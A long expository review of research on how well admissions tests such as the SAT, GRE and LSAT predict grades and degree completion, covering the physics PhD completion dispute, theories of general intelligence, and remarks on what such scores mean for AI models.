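The first two terms remove lasting differences between courses and changes that affected every course in a given year. β is the extra rise in the share of A grades in exposed courses after ChatGPT's release. Chirikov estimates it at 0.13, which means the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding than in a course with none. For a course with the average share of writing and coding, the equation implies an extra 3 points. Across all the courses, the share of A grades rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025.

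Chirikov found the rise in A grades almost entirely in courses where homework counted for a lot. Where homework made up 30 percent of the grade or less, the estimate was under 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. Where it made up more, the estimate was 16 points higher. He concludes that AI was doing students' work for them, since students who were learning more with AI's help should have done better on supervised exams too. The evidence is good but indirect, because he had no data on who used AI. He also ran a check using oral presentations, which AI should help with less, and found no significant effect, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the main one. The study covers a single university, and very few of its courses involved coding, so the result is mainly about writing.

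Grade compression is the first problem for anyone who uses grades as a criterion. In fully exposed courses, the standard deviation of grades within a course, typically 0.74 in 2022, fell by 0.09 more than in unexposed courses. Most of the change was at the top, where work that would once have earned an A− or a B+ now earned an A. Students who would have earned an A anyway could not get a higher grade, so the gap between them and their classmates narrowed.

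A second problem is that grades now depend partly on how much students used AI. If AI use is unrelated to SAT scores, it acts like random error. If it lowered the reliability of grades from 0.80 to 0.70, for example, a correlation of 0.40 between scores and grades would fall to about 0.37. The drop would be larger if weaker students gained most from AI, and there might be no drop if students with high scores also used it best. Grades also become harder to compare across courses, because students can get more help from AI on essays than on supervised exams. Comparisons between AI models and recent students are harder to interpret too, because the students' grades partly reflect help from AI.

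Chirikov's data were counts of grades in each course, without test scores, so they can't show whether the SAT has become a worse predictor. The nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a College Board study limited to math. *Using SAT Math Scores to Identify Risk of Low Performance* (Marini, Shaw and Guzman, 2026) covers first-year math courses at 57 colleges, for students who entered in 2018 and in 2023. It compares students who got a D or an F or withdrew from at least one math course with students who did not. The first group's SAT Math scores were lower by 0.44 standard deviations in 2018 and by 0.68 in 2023, while the gap in high school grades barely changed. Among students with a 3.0 high school GPA, the predicted risk of a D, an F or a withdrawal in 2018 was 47 percent for those with an SAT Math score of 400 and 25 percent for those with a 600. In 2023, the corresponding risks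 were 49 and 19 percent.

The SAT became better at identifying students who would struggle in math, but AI may not be the reason. The researchers designed the study around the pandemic, which disrupted math teaching in high schools. Many colleges also stopped requiring test scores between the two years, and the standard deviation of SAT Math scores in the sample grew from 96 to 104. This reduction in range restriction would make the test look more predictive even if nothing else had changed. AI also probably distorts failing grades in math less than some other grades, since Chirikov found no clear effect on D and F grades and math courses usually involve little writing. The SAT could therefore have become better at predicting who fails calculus even if it became worse at predicting who gets an A in history. To test this, researchers would need the SAT scores of students who entered before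 and after 2022, along with separate marks for their homework and their supervised exams.

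## What GRE and LSAT scores predict about graduate and law school

Applicants to graduate and law school have finished college or are about to, so they have already been through one round of selection. Test scores still help predict how well they will do. The average uncorrected correlation with first-year grades is about 0.24 for each main section of the GRE and 0.42 for the LSAT, compared with 0.32 for the SAT in college. GRE scores predict who finishes a degree less well than they predict grades, and researchers have argued for years about how weak that prediction is, especially in physics.

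### GRE scores and success in graduate school

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Predictive Validity of the Graduate Record Examinations* (Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones, 2001) averages the results of half a century of studies, with 6,589 correlations from 82,659 graduate students. It covers the Verbal and Quantitative sections as well as the GRE Subject Tests, which test knowledge of one field, such as chemistry or psychology. The table gives the average correlations, with the corrected figures in parentheses.

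| Outcome | Verbal | Quantitative | Subject Test | College grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-year grades | 0.24 (0.34) | 0.24 (0.38) | 0.34 (0.45) | 0.30 (0.33) |
| Grades over two or more years | 0.23 (0.34) | 0.21 (0.32) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.28 (0.30) |
| Comprehensive exams | 0.34 (0.44) | 0.19 (0.26) | 0.43 (0.51) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Faculty ratings | 0.23 (0.42) | 0.25 (0.47) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.35) |
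| Finishing the degree | 0.14 (0.18) | 0.14 (0.20) | 0.32 (0.39) | 0.12 (0.12) |
| Papers and conference talks | 0.07 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.11) | 0.17 (0.21) | no data |
| Citations of published work | 0.13 (0.17) | 0.17 (0.23) | 0.20 (0.24) | no data |

Kuncel and colleagues also studied how long students took to finish, but they had Verbal and Quantitative scores for only 160 students, and the results were inconsistent.

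The correction for grades is fairly easy to retrace. Graduate grades had a reliability of about 0.83, which raises the Verbal section's correlation from 0.23 to 0.25. Applicants' Verbal scores were spread about 1.3 times as widely as enrolled students' scores, and the simple formula for range restriction then gives 0.32. The researchers' procedure gives 0.34. They had the ratio of the two spreads for more than 1,100 samples, whereas some reviews of hiring tests took it from a handful of studies. But they counted as applicants everyone who took the GRE intending to study in the same broad area, and few programs draw applicants from so wide a range.

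Other figures in parentheses need more caution. For faculty ratings, Kuncel and colleagues used a reliability of 0.52, which comes from research on how supervisors rate employees. That correction alone raises 0.25 to 0.35. They also had no range restriction data for college grades and so did not correct for it, which makes it unfair to compare the Verbal section's 0.34 with the 0.30 for college grades. In the raw data, college grades predict graduate grades slightly better than either GRE section does.

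GRE Verbal and Quantitative scores each have a raw correlation of 0.14 with finishing the degree, which means each explains 2 percent of the variance. The corrected correlations raise that to only 3 or 4 percent. Results also varied widely between studies. Kuncel and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the true correlations for the Quantitative section lie between −0.13 and 0.53, so at some programs students with higher scores may be more likely to leave. The corrected average was 0.31 in mathematics and the physical sciences but −0.09 in the life sciences.

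GRE Subject Tests predicted degree completion about twice as well as the general sections. Kuncel and colleagues suggest two explanations but had no way to separate them. A student who already knows a lot of chemistry, for example, has a head start and has probably also found out that they like the subject.

The researchers also argue that even small correlations are useful. Suppose a program takes one applicant in ten and counts a student as successful if they do better than half of all graduate students. If the program chose at random, 50 percent of its students would succeed. Choosing by a test that correlates with performance at 0.10 would raise this to 57 percent, and choosing by one that correlates at 0.41, the corrected figure for Subject Tests and grades, would raise it to 78 percent. But programs already have college grades, which alone correlate at about 0.35 with a combined measure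 of graduate grades and faculty ratings, according to the averages in the study. Adding the Verbal and Quantitative scores raises this correlation to 0.53. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, again because the researchers couldn't fully correct the figure for college grades.

The results above combine master's and doctoral students. Kuncel, Wee and colleagues (2010) compared the two groups in *The validity of the Graduate Record Examination for master's and doctoral programs*, using nearly 100 studies and 10,000 students. GRE scores predicted first-year grades, overall grades and faculty ratings in both groups, with little or no difference between the groups in how well they did so.

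### Why a newer review found so much less

Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *The Predictive Validity of the GRE Across Graduate Outcomes*. In 1,659 results from 201 studies, GRE scores explained 4 percent of the variance in overall graduate grades, 2.56 percent in first-year grades and 3.24 percent across all outcomes. An earlier abstract, listed under Feldon and Litson (2023), covered a slightly different set of studies and had the same figures for grades, but 2.25 percent across all outcomes.

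Kuncel and colleagues' corrected correlations imply that GRE scores explain 10 to 14 percent of the variance in grades. We can see where the gap between the two studies comes from by taking the square roots of Feldon and colleagues' percentages, which turns them back into correlations, and comparing these with the average of Kuncel and colleagues' Verbal and Quantitative correlations.

| Outcome | Feldon and colleagues | Kuncel and colleagues, observed | Kuncel and colleagues, corrected |
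| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall grades | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| First-year grades | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Feldon and colleagues analyzed observed results, without the corrections used in the older review. Removing those corrections shrinks the gap between the two reviews from 0.13 to 0.02 for overall grades, and from 0.20 to 0.08 for first-year grades. The remaining 0.08 must come mostly from which studies each team included and when researchers carried them out.

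The studies certainly differed. Kuncel and colleagues analyzed 1,231 separate samples for first-year grades and 103 for overall grades. Most of the extra samples probably came from ETS, which gave the researchers its validity data in unaggregated form.

Feldon and colleagues found that the link between GRE scores and outcomes weakened significantly over time. Kuncel and colleagues had looked for such a trend in first-year grades, suspecting that grade inflation might have caused one, but found none; the year of a study correlated with its result at −0.01. Their search for studies ended in 1999, so both teams could be right if the decline came later. A decline in observed correlations would not necessarily mean that the test got worse, because admitting a narrower range of students or giving a narrower range of grades would have the same effect. To separate the effect of study selection from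 that of period, researchers would have to compare the two databases study by study.

Feldon and colleagues also report that 62 percent of the results were not statistically significant, and they treat those results as showing no predictive value. This is the weakest part of their case, because many small studies of a modest but real relationship would be expected to produce a large share of nonsignificant results. The samples in Kuncel and colleagues' first-year analysis averaged 37 students. If the true correlation were 0.24, a study of that size would miss the usual threshold for significance about 70 percent of the time.

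The newer review found weaker prediction of grades in samples with more students of color, but this trend was not statistically significant either. Newsom's (2025) lecture slides on psychological measurement cite two older works that found no differences by age, sex or race in how GRE scores predict outcomes.

### The dispute over physics doctorates

Few researchers had studied completion in a single field with a large sample until Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019) published *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*. The full title adds that these criteria "fail to predict doctoral completion". The researchers collected records on 3,962 students who had entered 24 American physics programs between 2000 and 2010, about an eighth of all who entered such programs in those years. Finishing is a yes-or-no outcome, so they modeled the odds of it, p/(1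 − p), where p is the probability that a student finishes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × college grades + b₂ × Quantitative + b₃ × Verbal + b₄ × Physics + terms for program rank, year and background

"Physics" is the score on the GRE's physics Subject Test. All GRE scores are in percentiles. Each b is the change in the log odds when that measure rises by one unit and everything else stays the same.

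For the whole sample, b₂ for the Quantitative section was 0.013 with a standard error of 0.004, which is statistically significant. A 50-point difference in Quantitative percentile corresponds to nearly double the odds of finishing. The coefficient for the physics test was 0.003 and not significant, and the one for the Verbal section was about zero. When US men and US women were analyzed separately, no GRE score was significant. US men at the 90th percentile on the Quantitative section were 9 percentage points more likely to finish than US men at the 10th, and the difference for US women was 12 points. College grades were significant in every group. Miller and colleagues concluded that physics programs were relying on "metrics that do not predict Ph.D. completion" and that these metrics screened out women and underrepresented minorities.

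Weissman (2019), a physicist, criticized the statistics in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* One objection is that two overlapping tests were used in the same equation. If you predict people's heights from the sizes of their left and right shoes, the equation can't separate their effects, so both coefficients are very uncertain and neither may look significant, though shoe size obviously predicts height. Quantitative and physics scores also overlap, if less completely, and an admissions committee needs to know what it would lose by dropping both.

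He also objects to treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. The Quantitative coefficient for US women was 0.017, larger than the 0.013 for the whole sample. It was not statistically significant because the sample included only 402 US women.

His most important objection is to controlling for program rank. Among students with the same grades and scores, those in the top third of programs had about twice the odds of finishing as those in the bottom third. Controlling for rank makes sense if this gap exists because top programs support their students better. But top programs may instead pick students with better research experience and recommendations, which the equation leaves out. Students admitted to a top program with low scores would then tend to have other strengths, just as admitted students with lower test scores can tend to have higher earlier grades. Comparing students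 only with others at similarly ranked programs would therefore understate the risk that low scores indicate among applicants.

Miller and colleagues had acknowledged that they couldn't tell these explanations apart. Their model estimates lower odds of finishing for Black and Hispanic students. Weissman sees this as a clue, because comparisons within ranks would produce that pattern if programs gave these groups some preference in admissions. Poor advising or an unwelcoming department could also produce it, and Miller and colleagues mention both.

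Miller, Zwickl and colleagues replied in *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria…”* (2020). Quantitative and physics scores correlated at 0.55 in their sample, which they considered too low to cause problems, and standard checks for overlapping predictors supported this view. When they fitted a model without program rank, the coefficient for the physics test was 0.0058, close to the 0.005 they had found before among US students, and again just short of significance.

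This second model doesn't really answer the objection about rank. Before fitting it, Miller and colleagues expressed each score relative to the average at the student's own program, so the coefficient still comes from comparing classmates. Classmates went through the same admissions process and are probably more alike than students at programs of similar rank.

The reply also contains figures that support Weissman's argument. The middle half of the students had Quantitative scores within 10 percentile points of each other, compared with 22 points among all test-takers planning to study physics. That is less than half the full range, though Miller and colleagues describe it as about two thirds and a minor issue. In addition to this range restriction, there is a ceiling effect, because most physics students score so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates them.

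They also compared several versions of the equation, using a measure that rewards fit and penalizes extra variables. In the full sample, the version with only college grades did clearly worse than the version with the GRE scores, and also worse than one with only the Quantitative score. Among US students, college grades alone did better than the Quantitative score alone, and among US women, the version with only college grades did best.

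Weissman (2020) then used the newly published correlations to combine the Quantitative and physics scores into one predictor. In the full sample, its coefficient was about 4.5 times its standard error, far beyond the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Among US students, the log odds of finishing are about 0.72 higher at the 90th percentile of the combined score than at the 10th, slightly more than the corresponding gap for college grades. An increase of that size would raise a 60 percent chance of finishing to about 75 percent.

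Weissman is right that the title's "fail to predict" is wrong. Together, the two tests predict completion in these data, even when the model includes program rank. They don't predict it strongly, and Weissman says the same of every measure in the model. Nobody knows how well the tests would predict completion among all applicants, because there are no records of how rejected applicants would have done.

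*Analyzing admissions metrics as predictors of graduate GPA* (Verostek, Miller and Zwickl, 2021) examined 1,955 physics students at 19 programs. College grades predicted both graduate grades and completion better than GRE scores did, though physics test scores were a small but statistically significant predictor of graduate grades.

### Completion in other fields

Studies of other doctorates conflict too. *Performance measures of racially underrepresented Ph.D. students in biomedical sciences* summarizes two of them. Moneta-Koehler and colleagues found that GRE scores did not predict which of 683 biomedical students graduated. Petersen and colleagues found that the scores did not predict which of 1,805 science and engineering students left in the first year.

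Bridgeman, Olivera-Aguilar and Holtzman of ETS point out in *The GRE as a predictor of persistence to a PhD* (2023) that the Petersen study covered four selective state universities. The men who dropped out had averaged 742 out of 800 on the Quantitative section, and those who stayed had averaged 723, so the study had almost no data on people with mediocre scores. In a study of 315 chemistry students at two universities, Bridgeman and Cline found that 14 percent of those in the top quarter on the Quantitative section dropped out, compared with 30 percent in the bottom quarter.

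To get a larger sample, Bridgeman and colleagues matched ETS's files with national enrollment records for 157,924 people who had said they wanted a doctorate. They counted students as persisting if they were still enrolled four years after taking the GRE. In the physical sciences, 78 percent of students in the top quarter of their program on the GRE essay persisted, compared with 40 percent in the bottom quarter. Students with higher Verbal scores were also more likely to persist, but students with higher Quantitative scores were less likely to. In the physical sciences, 50 percent of the top quarter on the Quantitative section persisted, compared with 75 percent of the bottom quarter. After the researchers accounted for whether students were international, the direction of the Verbal and Quantitative results was the same in every field.

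The enrollment records don't identify the degree a student was working toward, so a student who earned a master's in two years and left for a job counts as a dropout. In engineering, the odds that an international student was still enrolled were less than a twentieth of an American student's odds. A gap that large suggests that the outcome partly reflects who had come for a shorter degree. The study is very large, but it didn't measure whether students completed a doctorate, so it doesn't show that mathematical ability makes people quit.

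Even with perfect records of who earned a degree, it would be hard to predict completion from GRE scores. Bridgeman and colleagues cite a 2007 national survey in which the main reasons for leaving graduate programs included changes in family life, conflicts with a job, money and dissatisfaction with the program. Reasoning ability has little to do with most of these.

### LSAT scores and first-year law grades

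The evidence is better for law schools, at least about grades. The 2025 study in LSAC's February 2026 summary has results for 154 schools. The table gives the average correlations with first-year grades.

| Forecast from | Enrolled students, raw | Applicants, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT scores | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| College grades | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The LSAT predicts law school performance better than college grades do. Adding the LSAT to college grades raises the explained variance from 6 to 25 percent among enrolled students, and from 18 to 44 percent after correction. At most colleges, by contrast, high school grades predict performance at least as well as the SAT.

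Among enrolled students, LSAT scores and college grades are nearly uncorrelated (−0.05), so the variance they explain together is about the sum of what each explains alone. Among applicants, where the estimated correlation is 0.25, LSAT scores alone would explain 36 percent of the variance and college grades alone 18 percent, but the two together would explain only 44 percent.

Raw LSAT correlations at individual schools ranged from 0.15 to 0.61, and half the schools were between 0.38 and 0.47. With college grades added, the full range was 0.23 to 0.71.

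The LSAT's average raw correlation has stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 in every annual study since 2016. College grades have become a slightly weaker predictor, with their raw correlation falling from 0.27 to 0.24. Over the same period, the average college GPA of law students rose from 3.34 to 3.56, and the standard deviation of the schools' averages fell from 0.20 to 0.16. LSAC calls this a ceiling effect, though these figures describe differences between schools, not among classmates. Average LSAT scores also rose, but the schools' averages did not move closer together.

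Many applicants take the LSAT more than once, and their average score predicts law school grades slightly better than their highest, with raw correlations of 0.42 and 0.38. One likely reason is that luck affects an average less.

LSAC runs both the test and the studies, but the data are extensive and the results consistent enough that they are hard to dismiss. A more practical limit is that the results describe the old test. Even the newest students in the 2025 study, who started law school in fall 2024, applied before LSAC removed the logic games section that August.

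The LSAT predicts performance much better than the GRE, probably in part because of the grades each test is used to predict. GRE studies cover everything from music to engineering, while first-year law students take similar courses and are graded in similar ways. *Measuring Law Student Success from Admissions Through Bar Passage* (Curcio, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes most law courses as doctrinal, meaning that students read court opinions, work out the rules and apply them to new problems. The grade usually depends on one timed final exam. The LSAT is also a timed test of close reading and argument, so it closely resembles the exams that determine law school grades.

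### Practical courses and the bar exam

Law students also take experiential courses, in which they represent real clients under supervision, work in outside placements or handle simulated cases. Teachers grade students on untimed work such as drafting documents, finding facts, interviewing clients and using feedback. Curcio and colleagues compared the two kinds of course for 2,440 students who entered law school at Georgia State University or the City University of New York between 2009 and 2015.

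LSAT scores were particularly weak predictors of grades in experiential courses, at both schools and in the first year and later. College grades predicted grades in these courses as well as the LSAT did, and sometimes slightly better. Earlier studies that Curcio and colleagues review found little or no link between LSAT scores and either grades in legal research and writing or performance in oral arguments.

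Two schools are too few to represent all law schools, and these two may be unusual. At one of them, LSAT scores explained only 2 percent of the variance in first-year grades, about as low as the lowest school in LSAC's 2025 study. But the same students took both kinds of course, so a narrow range of LSAT scores can't easily explain why the test predicted one kind less well than the other. Even among people, the score is better evidence about timed exams than about the work lawyers do for clients, which is a reason for caution when interpreting an AI model's LSAT score.

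Law graduates have to pass a state's bar exam to practice there. At both schools, LSAT scores were somewhat related to passing on the first attempt, but law school grades were much stronger predictors. Once Curcio and colleagues accounted for grades in doctrinal courses, LSAT scores added little to the prediction, probably because those grades already reflect some of what the LSAT can predict about the bar exam. LSAT scores can still help forecast bar passage at the time of admission, when applicants have no law school grades.

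LSAT scores and doctrinal grades together explained about 30 percent of the variance in bar passage. Curcio and colleagues suspect that much of the rest depends on how graduates study for the exam, how confident they are, and whether jobs, money or family interfere. Grades in experiential courses were unrelated to passing. Curcio and colleagues see this as a reason to question the bar exam, because many lawyers and judges consider those courses essential preparation for practice.

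## Why a short test can forecast years of study

The SAT lasts a little over two hours and doesn't test history, chemistry or economics, but students with higher scores tend to earn higher grades over a year of such courses. This is largely because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others, so a few tasks give a rough idea of how someone will do on many.

Psychologists have argued for over a century about why a short test can forecast years of study. Their theories differ on what a new kind of test-taker, such as an AI, would need to have in common with people for a short test to forecast its later performance too.

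### One factor from many tests

When scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of tests that the US military gives to recruits, shows this pattern. *Scholastic Assessment or g?* (Frey and Detterman, 2004) analyzed the results of 11,878 young Americans who took its ten tests as part of a national survey. The table gives approximate correlations between four of the tests, calculated from the paper's figures.

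| | Word Knowledge | Arithmetic Reasoning | Mechanical Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic Reasoning | 0.76 | | |
| Mechanical Comprehension | 0.68 | 0.67 | |
| Coding Speed | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Coding Speed is a clerical test of looking up code numbers quickly. Its scores correlate at 0.61 with scores on a test of word meanings, although the two skills seem to have little in common.

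Factor analysis condenses a table like this. In the simplest version, each test gets one number, its loading (λ), and the aim is for the product of any two tests' loadings to come as close as possible to their correlation:

correlation between tests i and j ≈ λᵢ × λⱼ

With three tests, the loadings can be calculated exactly. Multiplying Word Knowledge's correlations with Arithmetic Reasoning and Mechanical Comprehension, then dividing by the correlation between those two tests, gives the square of Word Knowledge's loading, because the other loadings cancel. The loading is therefore √(0.76 × 0.68 / 0.67), or 0.88.

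Four tests have six correlations, and a single factor has only four loadings to reproduce them, so it may not fit. The best-fitting loadings are 0.91 for Word Knowledge, 0.88 for Arithmetic Reasoning, 0.73 for Mechanical Comprehension and 0.63 for Coding Speed. Multiplying the loadings of each pair of tests comes within about 0.04 of the actual correlation for five of the six pairs. For Mechanical Comprehension and Coding Speed, the product is 0.46 but the actual correlation is 0.39. These two skills have less in common than one factor implies, and a second factor would account for the difference.

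The first factor is g. A person's g score is a weighted sum of their test results, in which tests with higher loadings generally count for more. The published loadings imply that g accounts for 64 percent of the variance in scores across all ten military tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) gives 40 to 60 percent as the usual figure for intelligence tests.

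The pattern also holds for odder sets of tests. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* uses data from Project TALENT, which gave 59 tests to more than 300,000 American high school students around 1960. All 59 tests loaded positively on the first factor, with loadings from 0.86 for vocabulary and 0.85 for reading comprehension down to 0.20 for knowledge of hunting.

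About 36,000 of these students later earned a bachelor's degree and reported their college grades. If g were the only link between the tests and grades, each test's correlation with grades would equal its loading on g times the correlation between g and grades. This prediction is accurate for many of the tests. The predicted correlation was 0.22 for vocabulary and 0.25 for reading comprehension, and the actual ones were 0.22 and 0.26. The prediction is wrong for some others, such as knowledge of mechanical devices, which should have correlated with grades at 0.14 but didn't correlate with them at all.

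The pattern can be weaker in other groups and with other tests. GRE Quantitative and essay scores, for example, are almost uncorrelated, probably in part because many test-takers with strong math backgrounds write the essay in a second language.

### How closely SAT scores track g

Of the people who took the military tests, 917 had also taken the SAT. Frey and Detterman found that this group's SAT scores correlated 0.82 with g, or 0.86 when they allowed for a curved relationship. The SAT correlated with g about as strongly as the ordinary intelligence tests that some people in the survey had taken at school.

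Their second study found a much weaker correlation, 0.48, before correction. It compared SAT scores with scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal test of reasoning about visual patterns, for 104 undergraduates at a private university. The students' SAT scores averaged 1372, with a standard deviation of 119, compared with 226 in the first study. Correcting for this narrower range with the simple formula for range restriction raises the correlation to 0.72.

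The correction is debatable because the 226 comes from an older SAT with a different scale. Using 195, the spread among 2017 high school graduates who took the test, would give 0.67, though the test had changed again by then. Frey and Detterman also point out that the two studies may have measured somewhat different things. The military tests, like the SAT, depend heavily on what people have learned, while Raven's matrices depend more on reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

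Frey and Detterman then offered equations for converting SAT scores to IQs, which drew an objection from Bridgeman (2005), in *Unbelievable Results When Predicting IQ From SAT Scores*. The equations do produce strange results at the top of the scale. The first one is:

IQ = 40.06 + 0.126 × SAT − 0.0000471 × SAT²

The estimated IQ peaks at about 124 for an SAT total near 1340, then falls to 121 for a perfect 1600. The second equation, for the revised SAT, gives verbal scores a slightly negative weight, so a student with 800 in math and 500 in verbal gets an estimated IQ one point higher than a student with 800 in both.

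These flaws are a reason not to convert an individual's score to an IQ, but they don't undermine the correlation. Beaujean, Firmin and colleagues (2006), in *Validation of the Frey and Detterman (2004) IQ Prediction Equations*, tried the equations with a different intelligence test. Neither equation matched the best model for their data, in which either the SAT total or the verbal score alone was the best predictor. They still concluded that the SAT appears to measure general intelligence.

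Koenig, Frey and Detterman (2008) used the same national survey to study the ACT in *ACT and General Cognitive Ability*. They found a correlation of 0.77 between ACT scores and g among 1,075 people, as reported by Burgoyne, Stec and colleagues (2023) in *The ACT Predicts Academic Performance*. Frey (2019) puts later estimates of this correlation for the SAT between roughly 0.5 and 0.9, depending on the sample and the definition of intelligence, in *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*.

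The SAT and ACT figures may not hold for the GRE and LSAT, whose takers are older and more selected. But those tests probably also depend heavily on g. The LSAT and the GRE's Verbal section consist largely of reading and reasoning about texts, and reading comprehension had one of the highest loadings on g in Project TALENT. GRE Verbal and Quantitative scores also correlate at 0.45, as one would expect if both reflect a common factor.

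### Three explanations for the pattern

The oldest explanation, from the psychologist Charles Spearman, is that people differ in a general ability, called g, that affects their performance on every test. Researchers have proposed many possible bases for g, including processing speed, working memory (holding and manipulating information for a short time) and how well the energy-producing parts of cells function. Schmank, Goring and colleagues object in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) that after more than a century nobody has identified a psychological basis for g.

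If Spearman is right, the same pattern of correlations should appear in any group of test-takers who differ in some factor that affects all their skills. Among AI models, that factor might be the amount of training. If so, the correlations would be weaker among models with about the same amount of training.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores on different tests can correlate without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small processes, which vary from person to person independently of one another, and a test score is the sum of the processes that the test requires. If one test requires a random 600 of them and another a random 500, the tests will share about 300, and the correlation between their scores will be about 300 / √(600 × 500), or 0.55.

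More generally, if two tests require shares p and q of the processes, their expected correlation is √p × √q. The factor model has the same form, with √p and √q as the loadings, so a factor analysis of many such tests would find a single general factor even though the example assumes no general ability. Conway and colleagues report that, on statistical grounds alone, both models can explain the positive manifold.

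A weakness of Thomson's theory is that he never said what the processes were. Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is more specific. In their account, test questions draw on several processes for controlling attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and on others specific to verbal or spatial material, for instance. Many different tests need the attention processes, but no single process is necessary for every question. The theory gives the chance of a correct answer as a product with one term for each domain:

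P(correct) = product over domains of 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), where S = sum over the domain's processes of a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the person's level on a process, b is the question's difficulty in that domain, and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak performers. Because the formula adds processes within a domain but multiplies across domains, strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for poor control of attention. Someone with a 50 percent chance of managing the attention part of a puzzle and a 90 percent chance on the spatial part will solve it 45 percent of the time. Perfect spatial skills would raise that only to 50 percent.

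The evidence for this theory is mixed. In an experiment described in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, extra load on people's control of attention lowered their scores on Raven's matrices, while extra load on their short-term storage of sounds or images did not, which fits the theory. But *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) looked for the attention processes in data from tasks meant to measure them, and the general factors it found reflected overall processing speed, which seems closer to a single common cause.

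Overlap would produce the same pattern in a new kind of test-taker only if its skills shared components and those components varied among test-takers of that kind. The overlap would also have to be similar to that in people for the same tests to predict performance on the same other tasks. A person uses some of the same attention to do arithmetic and to follow an argument. A system that sends its arithmetic to a calculator program and reads some other way would have less overlap between those two skills.

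Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary understands more of what she reads and so learns more words. In a simplified version with two abilities, the final level of each is its own starting potential plus m times the final level of the other. If the two potentials are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the final levels is 2m / (1 + m²). When m = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55, the same as in the example with Thomson's processes.

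Schmank and colleagues describe evidence from Kan and colleagues that networks of directly connected abilities fit intelligence data better than models with a general factor. This gives mutualism some support, but correlations measured at one time are weak evidence about how abilities grew. Studies that follow children over several years can better test whether gains in one skill lead to gains in another.

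Mutualism holds that skills correlate because they strengthen one another as they develop, so a test-taker's history matters as well as its present skills. AI models' skills would also correlate if training in one improved others, as reading does for children, but they might not if developers could add skills one at a time with little effect on the rest.

All three mechanisms can produce the same correlation, so if AI models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, that wouldn't show that the cause is the same as in people. The cause matters when someone changes a model. If one general ability explains all of a model's scores, an improvement on one test should come with improvements on others. If the scores are high because its developers trained it on many separate skills, further practice on one test may raise only that test's score.

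### What remains after removing g

Coyle and Pillow (2008), in *SAT and ACT Predict College GPA After Removing g*, tested whether g accounts for the link between admissions tests and grades. They used test scores and first-year grades from 161 students at one university and from a national survey of 8,984 young people. They estimated g from other mental tests and split each student's SAT or ACT score into the part that g accounts for and a remainder. The remainder generally still predicted grades. Burgoyne and colleagues note that its effect in three of the four analyses was about as large as the ordinary correlation between the test and grades.

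Burgoyne and colleagues studied 182 students in two introductory psychology classes to find out what besides general intelligence (g) might explain why the ACT predicts test results. ACT scores alone explained 27 percent of the variance in test results in one class and 25 percent in the other. Adding the ACT to a forecast that already included g raised the explained variance by 21 and 19 percentage points. The researchers then added prior knowledge of psychology, motivation, interest in the subject, conscientiousness, self-control and grit, one at a time. None of these substantially reduced the ACT's contribution, and neither did study time in an analysis of the first test of the semester.

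The contribution of g was small in this study partly because g was measured imprecisely. The researchers estimated it from four tests that took 21 minutes in all, and the estimate had a reliability of 0.65. If the ACT measures g better than those tests do, it will still predict grades when scores on those tests are held constant, even if it predicts grades only because it measures g. After correction for unreliability and range restriction, the correlation between the ACT and g rises from 0.65 to 0.95, which leaves about 10 percent of the variance in ACT scores unrelated to g. Burgoyne and colleagues reply that this 10 percent is still enough to affect grades, and that Coyle and Pillow got a similar result with better measures of g. They are probably right that something besides g is involved, but their data can't show how much it contributes.

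The Project TALENT study seems to be evidence against this. After controlling for g, it found that most of its 59 tests added little or nothing to the forecast of college grades, though the 59 did not include the SAT or ACT. The test that added most covered the grammatical roles of words in sentences, and a punctuation test also added something. However, students with high scores in mechanical reasoning earned lower grades than their g scores would suggest.

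Admissions tests may measure g along with language skills that students learn in school and use in most college courses, which would fit both sets of results. Burgoyne and colleagues also found a hint of this. The ACT's English section made a significant independent contribution in one of their two classes, while the math and science sections contributed almost nothing in either class.

They also suggest that admissions tests might resemble college exams in another way, since both have serious consequences. Students try hard on them and may feel anxious, whereas volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to care about their scores. Some of the ACT's predictive power could therefore come from how students perform under pressure. An AI model has no college place at stake, so its score would be a poor guide to how a student handles that pressure.

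### Learning, effort and staying enrolled

Students' grades also depend on what they learn after they take the admissions test. The psychology students answered the same 50 questions on the first and last days of the course. Students with higher g knew more on the first day, and those who knew more on the first day knew more on the last. Once the analysis included first-day knowledge, the direct effect of g on last-day knowledge was 0.11 on a standardized scale, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. General ability seems to have helped these students mainly through what they had already learned.

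A test of existing skills may forecast learning because what someone knows is, very roughly, their rate of learning times their exposure to the material. Two 17-year-olds at similar schools have had similar exposure, so the one who knows more has probably learned faster and will probably continue to do so. The inference is weaker if one of them went to a much better school. It fails for a language model trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, because its huge vocabulary is no sign of fast learning. The model may still learn quickly from a textbook or a professor's corrections, but that would need a separate test.

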